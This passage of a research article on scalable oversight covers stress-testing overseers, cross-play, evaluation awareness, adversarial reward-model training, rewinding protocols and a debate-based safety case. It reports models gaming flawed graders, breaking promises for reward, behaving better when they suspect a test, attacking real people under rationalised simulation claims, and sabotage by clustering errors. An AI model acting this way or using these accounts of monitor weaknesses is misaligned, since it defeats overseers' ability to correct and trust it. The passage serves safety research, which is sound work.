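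The researchers gave various flaws to the overseer that estimated that score. A negligent overseer ignored two of the bad words, and a biased one halved their similarity to the clue, so both overrated risky clues.

The researchers compared three methods of oversight. In the simplest, the overseer judged the clue alone. In "consultancy", the model also listed its target words, and the overseer decided whether the program would guess them all. In the critique method, a critic trained alongside the model claimed that a particular bad word would come before one of the target words, and the overseer only had to check these claims.

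In the stress test, the model received extra reward when the flawed overseer rewarded it more than a flawless reference overseer did. This incentive has to leave the reward unchanged whenever the two overseers agree. One formula with this property is R + λ(R − R*), where R is the flawed overseer's reward, R* is the reference overseer's, and λ sets the strength of the incentive. The table shows averages over 4,096 new games.

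| Method | Overseer's flaw | True score, ordinary reward | True score, stress test | Overseer's accuracy, ordinary → stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 | 43% → 25% |
| Overseer alone | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 | 41% → 22% |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 | 71% → 67% |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 | 71% → 65% |
| Critique | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 | 91% → 91% |
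| Critique | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 | 72% → 65% |

The true scores were all fairly close under the ordinary reward but differed more under the stress test. With the negligent overseer alone, the true score fell by more than a third, while the overseer's own estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00. The critic prevented nearly all of the drop in the true score by naming the bad words that the overseer would have skipped. It could do little about bias, because a biased overseer also misjudges the critic's claims.

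That success is partly due to the game. The most damaging critique is always the bad word most similar to the clue, which also determines the true score. A critic therefore can't win with a persuasive but false objection, whereas Google DeepMind's critic did.

A small drop doesn't prove safety either. The researchers also tried a simple search, which sampled eight clues and kept the one with the highest reward. Under consultancy with the negligent overseer, the stress test cut the search's true score from 2.16 to 1.09, but the trained model's only from 2.70 to 2.35. The search had exposed a weakness that the trained model had made little use of. The researchers weren't sure why the search's score fell further, but suspected that the search was fitting noise in the guessing program.

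The test also covers only one kind of failure. Testing whether a method would catch a model that deliberately does poor work would require a reward that pushes the reference score down while keeping the flawed overseer's score above a set level.

### Cross-play with a neutral partner

Cross-play should show whether a verifier has learned its partner prover's habits, provided the developer can rule out a simpler explanation for any drop in detection: the other provers are harder to catch, or the other verifiers are weaker.

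Suppose two training runs each produce a prover and a verifier. The developer adds prover C, trained without any of the verifiers, and a newcomer verifier, trained without any of the provers. The table gives invented figures for the share of each prover's wrong answers that each verifier rejects on the same questions.

| | Prover A | Prover B | Prover C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 90% | 72% | 72% |
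| Verifier B | 70% | 88% | 70% |
| Newcomer | 52% | 52% | 52% |

On prover A's answers, verifier A beats the newcomer by 38 points. It would be a mistake to put all of that down to familiarity with its partner. On prover C's answers, where neither has an advantage, verifier A still leads by 20 points, so the newcomer is simply a weaker verifier. The other 18 points are specific to the partnership:

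(90 − 52) − (72 − 52) = 18

Verifier B gives the same result. It trails verifier A by 20 points on prover A but by only 2 on prover C, which is again a difference of 18 points. If verifier A had also caught 90% of prover C's errors, the calculation with the newcomer would give zero, and verifier A would just be a good verifier.

These differences of differences are noisy. With 200 wrong answers in each cell, the 18-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points.

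Cross-play can also miss co-adaptation. If every run starts from the same base model and learns the same private habits, the partners are interchangeable and the cross-play table shows no sign of dependence. The risk is greater when all the players come from one run, as in Google DeepMind's check.

The two partners' adaptations can also cancel out. If prover A has learned verifier A's blind spots as thoroughly as verifier A has learned prover A's habits, the 90% might instead be 72%, and the table would show no partner effect even though both models had adapted heavily. Testing verifier A on a copy of prover A saved before the prover learned the verifier's latest weaknesses would help separate the two adaptations.

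### Training a new opponent against a frozen policy

Cross-play uses opponents that already exist, and nobody trained them to beat this policy in particular. For a harder test, the developer freezes the policy and trains a new opponent against it. Game theorists use the term exploitability for what this test estimates. If u(o, π) is the average payoff of opponent o against policy π, and v is the payoff an opponent would get at equilibrium in a zero-sum game, then

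exploitability = max over o of u(o, π) − v

Nobody can find the best possible opponent for a language model, so a trained opponent gives only a lower limit on how exploitable the model is. FAR AI tested KataGo this way and found a weakness that years of ordinary play had not exposed.

Suppose a critic that trained with the policy now finds the error in 20% of the policy's wrong solutions, while a new critic learns to find it in 60%. Most of the errors are therefore detectable, and the old critic misses many of them. The old critic might be bad at finding errors in general, which can be tested on a policy it did not train with. If it finds the error in 60% of that policy's wrong solutions, general weakness does not explain the gap, and the original policy has probably learned to make the mistakes that this critic overlooks.

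The new critic's reward should come from errors confirmed by reference answers. If it came from the judge's verdicts, the critic could learn to fool the judge, and the result would measure the judge's weaknesses instead of the policy's. The amount of training also matters, since an attack that fails after 1,000 steps might succeed after 10,000. OpenAI's prover-verifier study therefore recorded how many steps each new sneaky prover needed to break a frozen verifier.

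### Removing or swapping the overseer

Comparing a policy's answers with and without an overseer can reveal whether it relies on opposition. In a debate where a frozen solver answers first, removing the critic doesn't change the solver's input, so only what the solver is told about the critic can change its answer. When an agent works over many steps, an overseer can intervene along the way, so removing the overseer can itself change what the agent does.

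Suppose a solver gets 75% of problems right when its prompt warns of a critic. It gets 74% when the warning is reworded and 66% when an unrelated sentence replaces it. The reworded version is the control, and it suggests that unfamiliar wording lowers accuracy by about one point. The other 8 points of the drop to 66% come from losing the warning itself.

The prompt can also vary the overseer to give more detail, for example by announcing either an expert who checks every line or a small model that reads only the conclusion. If accuracy falls with a weaker announced overseer, the solver is taking less care when it is less likely to be caught. All of these figures mean little, however, if the solver doesn't treat the prompt as true.

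### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a way around this problem. They trained the model further on invented news articles, memos and academic papers that treated the grader's preferences as established fact, rather than stating those preferences in the prompt. Each set contained about 9,200 documents, half on what the grader wants and half on what another party, such as users, wants.

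In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The conflict is necessary because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, and write comprehensions to please them. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions)

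A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, and one that always follows users has a gap of −1. A gap of 0 is ambiguous, because a model that ignores both has the same gap as one that follows each half the time.

The researchers applied this to four stages of the o3 run. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation against each other in pairs, using three features of coding style, which took 36 retrained models per stage. Averaged over 14 coding tests, models from later stages favored the grader more strongly over each of the other three. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so later models had not just become more responsive to documents about any authority.

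In a separate test involving honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could not finish its coding task without it. The documents described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty, and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the other.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
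|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Teaching it that the grader rewarded completion therefore changed little, perhaps because it already assumed this. It kept its promise once it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, the gap was again small early in the run and large late.

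Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards had an average gap of 86 points on list comprehensions, against 33 for the original model. For a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The researchers also trained models to please one particular authority, and the method identified the right authority every time on short programming tasks. On three other tests, though, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. A single small gap is therefore hard to interpret, and the growth of the gap across the o3 run is better evidence.

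None of these models faced an opponent, and a model can depend on a critic without depending on a grader. It might have learned to recheck its sums whenever a prompt mentions a critic, without having learned what earns reward. Its grader gap would be near zero, but it would still get worse when the critic disappeared. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, would respond to a critic only because the critic affects what the judge accepts. If it came to believe that the judge ignored critiques, it would become careless even with a critic present.

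The same method could directly measure how much a model relies on opposition. One copy of the model would learn, from documents, that a critic reviews every answer, and another copy would learn that no critic does. Both copies would be given the same description of the scoring standards.

### When the model suspects a test

Tests that remove an overseer work only if the model believes that the overseer has gone. Højmark and colleagues describe models that saw through simpler tests based on prompts. One model chose the users' preference over the grader's, which looked like loyalty to users, but it did so only because it reasoned that graders would reward this choice.

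*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

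A test for dependence on a verifier could miss most of the effect if the model suspects a check even when no overseer is mentioned. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it thinks somebody is checking and 60% when it doesn't, a true difference of 30 points. The tester removes every mention of an overseer, but the model still suspects a check in 96% of runs and takes its usual care in those. Its measured accuracy is 0.96 × 90 + 0.04 × 60 = 88.8%, a drop of only 1.2 points, so it looks almost independent of its overseer. The real distortion may well be smaller, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it is being tested.

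Discarding the suspicious runs would not solve this. Only 4% of runs would remain, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For the previous model, the figures were 72% and 11%.

A model's awareness that it is being tested does no harm to the test if the model behaves the same way regardless. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this property evaluation invariance and complains that Anthropic has published too little about it. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic's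 published assessment gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a task with an obvious way to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This measures almost directly how much a model's behaviour depends on being watched, but the experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had unintended, exploitable flaws, so its good record on tasks built to catch cheating may partly reflect an ability to recognise them.

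A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens good results more than bad ones. If accuracy holds up after the overseer has supposedly gone, the model may not have believed that the overseer was gone. Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an AISI cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

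## How to prevent dependence

A developer who finds or expects dependence can change the verifier, limit how far training optimises against it, or change the game's structure. For example, the developer can change the verifier by making a judge commit to its own answer first or by restarting the verifier every round, and can change the game by setting a word limit for critics. Most remedies address the system's fit to its verifier. Its reliance on opposition is harder to remove, and the most detailed plan for using debate includes no attempt to remove it.

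### Training a reward model on the answers that fool it

Training tends to expose a reward model's errors eventually, so a developer has reason to look for them first. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) automates this search with a method called Adv-RM. The method uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker, a language model, to write answers that score high with the targeted reward model and very low with a second one. The second model's score serves as a proxy for the answer's true quality, so the search needs no human labels.

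If R₁ is the score from the model under attack and R₂ the score from the second model, the attacker's reward for answer y to prompt x is

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y)

as long as R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt. Below that average, the attacker gets a much lower reward. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, and a large value is important. Suppose one answer scores 4 with the first model and 1 with the second, while another scores 1.5 and −1. With λ at 1, the first answer earns more (3 against 2.5), although both models like it and differ only about how much. With λ at 10, the first answer earns −6 and the second 11.5, so the attacker learns to write answers that the second model considers bad.

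Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark. An attack succeeded if the reward model ranked the attacker's answer above a second answer and an independent judge ranked it below.

| Reward model | Answers it overrated | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Repeat the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
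| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Have gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | Lack punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The 24% probably reflects a mistake by the judge. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial answers may also fool language-model judges, and here the judge and the reward model both belong to the Llama family.

To repair a reward model, the researchers paired about 1,000 of the attacker's answers with good ordinary ones, marked the ordinary answer as better in each pair, and added the pairs to the original training data. They trained a new reward model from scratch on the combined data and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

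Policies trained on the repaired reward models stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones. Their best score improved only a little, at least in the experiments where a larger reward model served as ground truth. The main benefit was that the score fell less afterwards. The difference between the reward models hardly showed on a conventional benchmark, where the repaired one scored 84.0 and the ordinary one 83.3. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

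Performance dropped when the researchers added many more than 1,000 adversarial examples, perhaps because the examples were too similar to each other. They also considered a simpler remedy, penalising the policy whenever the two reward models disagree. Disagreement predicted low quality well in the attacker's answers (its correlation with quality was −0.70) but barely at all in ordinary answers (−0.05), so a penalty would mostly add noise.

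The method's main weakness is that it can't find errors that both reward models share. The attacker is rewarded for finding answers on which two models disagree, so its training selects against attacks that transfer from one model to another. The low transfer that Bukharin and colleagues found therefore doesn't show that shared errors are rare. An ordinary policy's training doesn't select against shared errors, and in Zhou's experiment with a model that judged its own mathematics, training produced errors that judges from three model families missed.

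### A limit on the verifier's mistakes

Adv-RM is supported by measurements but has no proven guarantee. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for a verifier that keeps learning, but only under strong assumptions. The verifier reads a chain of reasoning and either accepts it or identifies the first wrong step. An expert then reveals the right verdict, and the verifier updates. Accepting a wrong step is a soundness mistake, and rejecting a correct one is a completeness mistake.

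In the simplest case, the verifier has a finite list of candidate rules for checking steps, and one of the rules is perfect. The verifier follows the majority of the rules that have been right so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, it eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. The perfect rule always remains, so a verifier that starts with a million rules can make at most 19 mistakes, however long it runs.

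This argument holds wherever the reasoning comes from, so even a generator trained to fool this verifier could not cause more than 19 mistakes. But the expert has to keep supplying the right verdicts, which is rarely practical in scalable oversight.

A verifier that must never accept a wrong step may reject a lot of correct reasoning. With a million candidate rules, it can make as many as 999,999 such rejections. This worst case occurs when each rule rejects exactly one chain of reasoning, a different one for each rule, because the verifier then has to reject each chain until it has ruled out the corresponding rule. If it is allowed one soundness mistake (accepting a wrong chain), it makes at most one mistake in total, since it can accept everything until it meets the one bad chain. Balcan and colleagues work out the best possible trade-off between the two kinds of mistake for any set of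 rules.

There is also a proven guarantee for a verifier that has finished learning and no longer has an expert to correct it. The generator proposes one step at a time, trying again whenever the verifier rejects a proposal. After too many rejections, the system answers "I don't know". Suppose a generator gets each step right half the time and a problem takes ten steps. On its own, it solves about one problem in 1,000. With a perfect verifier and up to 14 tries per step, it fails on fewer than one in 1,000. With a learned verifier, the chance of a wrong answer is no greater than the verifier's rate of soundness mistakes on new problems, and more training examples can reduce that rate.

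This guarantee holds for a fixed generator. It also holds for one that adapts its proposals to earlier verdicts on the same problem, provided that it starts afresh on the next problem and that new problems come from the same source as the training problems. A reinforcement learning policy does not start afresh, because every update carries over what it learned from earlier verdicts. For that policy, as for a hostile one, only the limit on total mistakes applies, and only while the expert is present. A developer could freeze the policy after training and then train a verifier for it. That would protect users but would not undo any bad behavior the policy had already learned.

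Two further assumptions that matter in practice are that one of the candidate rules is perfect and that each step can be judged from the problem and the steps before it. The second assumption suits mathematics better than, say, research strategy, where a step may turn out to be a mistake only much later.

### Why copying a perfect verifier can fail

Balcan and colleagues show that training a new verifier to imitate recordings of a perfect one, though simpler, can fail in a way that more careful copying doesn't fix. In their counterexample, the generator works normally until the verifier rejects a correct step. After that, it often proposes one particular wrong step that it almost never proposes otherwise.

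A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so its transcripts rarely contain the wrong step that the generator would propose after such a rejection. A copy trained on those transcripts will eventually reject a correct step by mistake. The generator then proposes the wrong step, which the copy has not been trained to reject. The copy could reject everything unfamiliar, but then it would also reject a large share of correct steps.

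Let m be the number of training examples and d the VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied the candidate verifiers are. In this example, a copy that doesn't reject a large share of correct work must accept wrong reasoning at a rate of at least about d/m. A verifier trained on the consequences of its own verdicts can reduce that rate to about 1/m, though it still rejects correct work at a rate of about d/m. If d is 100 and m is 10,000, and we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, this training can reduce the rate of accepting wrong reasoning from 1% to 0.01%.

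The expert doesn't always have to be present for this kind of training. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and someone has written them all down, a program can check whether a step belongs to one of them. But Balcan and colleagues ran no experiments, and they designed their generator to make copying fail. We don't yet know how often real models behave like that generator.

### Stopping early and staying close

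A developer who can't repair the verifier can train less hard against it. Early stopping ends the run before the policy has learned much about the verifier's errors. A distance penalty lets the run continue but charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the usual form, which Bukharin and colleagues also describe, training maximises the average of

R(x, y) − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the verifier's score, π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

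The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β), the starting probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the score. Suppose answers with a certain feature score 1.0 and all others score 0.6. The table shows how common the feature becomes if training reaches the optimum.

| β | Feature starts in 0.1% of answers | Feature starts in 40% of answers |
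|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 75% | More than 99.9% |

A β of 0.1 or 0.2 works very well if the rare feature is an exploit and the common one is careful reasoning. But if the rare feature is a new and better method of solving the problem, the penalty holds it back just as firmly. This limits capability, because the penalty keeps the policy close to what the starting model already did fairly often, and training a more capable system is partly meant to get beyond that. The penalty also does little against an exploit that is common from the start.

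Choosing β is difficult because a small change can have a large effect. In the example, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the rare feature from 5% of answers to 75%. The verifier's score also rises, but this doesn't show whether the feature is an exploit or an improvement. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with judges of general instruction-following, the policies learned to exploit their judges despite a distance penalty.

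Early stopping has the same problem with timing. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments with ordinary reward models, the policies peaked after about 50 steps in one setting and 80 in the other. The researchers knew this because they had a stronger reward model or outside judges score the policies. A developer without these would see only a rising reward. People can notice when a policy has gone badly wrong, but asking them is expensive and they easily miss a small decline.

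In Google DeepMind's experiment on mathematics, stopping judge-only training at exactly the right moment would still have left the system 4.7 points below one trained on reference answers. The gap can be wider when a run covers several kinds of task. If hacking starts after 50 steps on essays but programming would keep improving for 500, any single stopping point either allows hacking on essays or cuts short the improvement in programming.

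Adv-RM mainly makes it less important to stop training at the right time. It barely raised the best score a policy reached, so a developer who knew when to stop would have gained little from it. But nobody knows when to stop without ground truth, and a reward model that stays reliable for two or three times as long gives developers much more room to misjudge it.

### Running the same model again

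The remaining approach is to change the game between the system and its verifier so that the system no longer benefits from exploiting the verifier. Debate is meant to do this by adding an opposing model, but the theory assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider that assumption unrealistic and work with a single untrusted model, which has to prove to the overseer that its output is correct.

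No such proof can be efficient for every task. If one wrong answer from a human expert could change the output, the overseer has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues therefore focus mainly on robust tasks, whose output stays the same even if a small share ε of the expert's answers changes. Even for these tasks, their protocols either require a lot of work from the overseer or rely on cryptography and hold only against models with limited computing power.

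*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* makes oversight more efficient by rewinding the AI model, which an overseer can't do to a person. The overseer saves the model's exact state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks a different question. The model then has no memory of the first question.

1. The overseer describes the task as a fixed computation in which some steps put a yes-or-no question to an expert.
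2. The model carries out the computation and states the output. It also prepares a record of every intermediate result, including the expert's answers, in a code that makes any two different records differ in many places. The overseer does not read the record but saves the model's state.
3. The overseer asks for a few symbols of the record and restores the saved state before each request. Over several rounds of such requests, it checks that the recorded steps lead to the stated output if the recorded expert answers are right.
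4. The overseer picks some of the expert questions at random, recovers the recorded answers, and puts the same questions to the real expert.
5. The overseer accepts the output only if every check succeeds.

Rewinding the model prevents it from inventing the record as it answers. If it remembered earlier requests, it could choose each new symbol to fit those it had already given. Without that memory, its replies are equivalent to symbols read from a record completed before the first request.

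The guarantee follows from robustness, because the model can reach a wrong output only by falsifying more than a share ε of the expert's answers. If ε is 10%, the overseer checks 18 random answers, and the chance that all 18 are genuine is at most 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. Including the possible errors in the other steps, a false output gets through one run of the protocol at most a third of the time. Five runs reduce that bound to 0.4% and require 90 expert answers, whether the full task involves a thousand expert questions or a billion. The bound holds even if the model has unlimited computing power, and no other model has to be honest.

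Rewinding a model to an earlier state does not guarantee independence if the model can store information that rewinding doesn't erase. An agent that can write to an outside file might leave itself a note about earlier requests. Developers would have to run the rewinding protocol in a closed environment, which is awkward for agents whose work involves the internet.

### What the overseer pays compared with debate

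*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* compares its overseer with debate's judge only informally. Debate still requires very little work from the judge, who may have to settle only the last disputed point. A rewinding overseer needs a number of expert answers proportional to 1/ε, plus computing time that grows roughly with the length of the input and output. Before the first use, it must also process a description of the whole computation, but it can reuse the result for every later input.

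The difference is greatest for tasks that aren't robust. In the debate about the number of primes up to a million, a judge could decide the winner by checking one number. If each check were a question to an expert, changing a single answer would change the count, so a rewinding overseer would have to ask about every number. Debate can handle such a task because it assumes an honest opponent who knows where the error is.

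Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority view. This helps little when a single passage can decide the verdict. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages, all of which must be acceptable, and five experts judge each one. Changing three answers about one passage can change the verdict, so the task tolerates only two changes in 5,000 answers. At that level of robustness, the overseer would have to check 4,480 of the 5,000 answers. Redundancy works much better when the verdict depends on the overall balance of evidence. Prover-estimator debate has a similar limitation because it requires stable arguments.

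No one has yet reported using the protocol to train a model. The published experiment is a proof of concept in which the computation runs a simple image classifier on many partial views of a handwritten digit and takes a majority vote. With 67 million views, the overseer needed a median of only 80 classifier outputs and about an eighth of the time direct computation would have taken. The prover needed about 60 times as long as direct computation. With fewer than about seven million views, direct computation would have been faster for the overseer.

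The paper acknowledges that this test was easy. The researchers chose images for which the vote was robust, and an overseer could have estimated a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. They also treated saving and restoring the model's state as taking no resources, which would not be true for a large language model.

If the protocol did work in training, it would remove the opponent and any co-adaptation between debaters, but the policy could still become fitted to the verifier. The protocol shows that the output is what the computation would give with the expert's real answers, and those answers can be wrong. For example, a policy that writes contracts could still learn to write clauses that experts approve but shouldn't. The guarantee also doesn't cover how the policy behaves once the checks end.

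### A safety case that keeps the opponent

That last problem is central to Buhl and colleagues' safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by inventing results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

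The argument requires four conditions. Debate training must reach an approximate equilibrium, not just a local one. At that equilibrium, the agent must be wrong in only a small share of cases. That share must stay within a limit while the agent is in use. An agent with that error rate must also be unable to cause serious harm.

The first two parts depend on conditions familiar from debate theory, including reliable human judgement and a protocol that doesn't reward obfuscated arguments. The developers also need evidence against exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the answering model and training its opponent further. If the answering model's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. This would also reveal some co-adaptation, as the exploitability test would.

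The third part depends on the plan to continue debate and retraining on every action and answer while the agent is in use. As an additional check on the finished paper, a version of the model trained to assess it goes through several debates about whether the paper is sound. The developers use the paper only if it passes all of them.

This arrangement lets the agent depend on its opponent, because the argument holds even if the agent is honest only while an opponent is there to contradict it. It requires a debate about every action for as long as the system runs. It also gives the two models far more time to adapt to each other than an ordinary training run would, so developers would have to keep repeating the test with a newly trained opponent.

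The fourth part requires low stakes, meaning that serious harm would take many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 100 actions per run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions in the same run. If errors occur independently, the chance of sabotage in a given run is less than one in ten million. But the average would also be 1% if nine runs had no bad actions and the tenth had ten. An agent that wanted to sabotage the research would group its errors this way, so the developers need a limit on errors within each run as well as on average. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error has the worst possible effect, and they reset the data centre so that errors cannot build up between runs. They acknowledge that copies of the same system might still coordinate without communicating.

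*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from practice in older safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The AI versions tend to justify a finished system at deployment. The debate sketch does better in one respect, because it specifies how to train the system and how to keep correcting it in use. It is still far from complete, and Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques can't support a strong argument of this kind.

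The plan also stops working when a single action could do great harm, because retraining after the harm comes too late. Developers could hold the debate over several possible actions before the agent takes any of them, which would reduce the errors but not eliminate them. Otherwise, they would need evidence that the agent also behaves well when it isn't under scrutiny. Nobody yet knows how to get that evidence, which is why the low-stakes version keeps the opponent in place.
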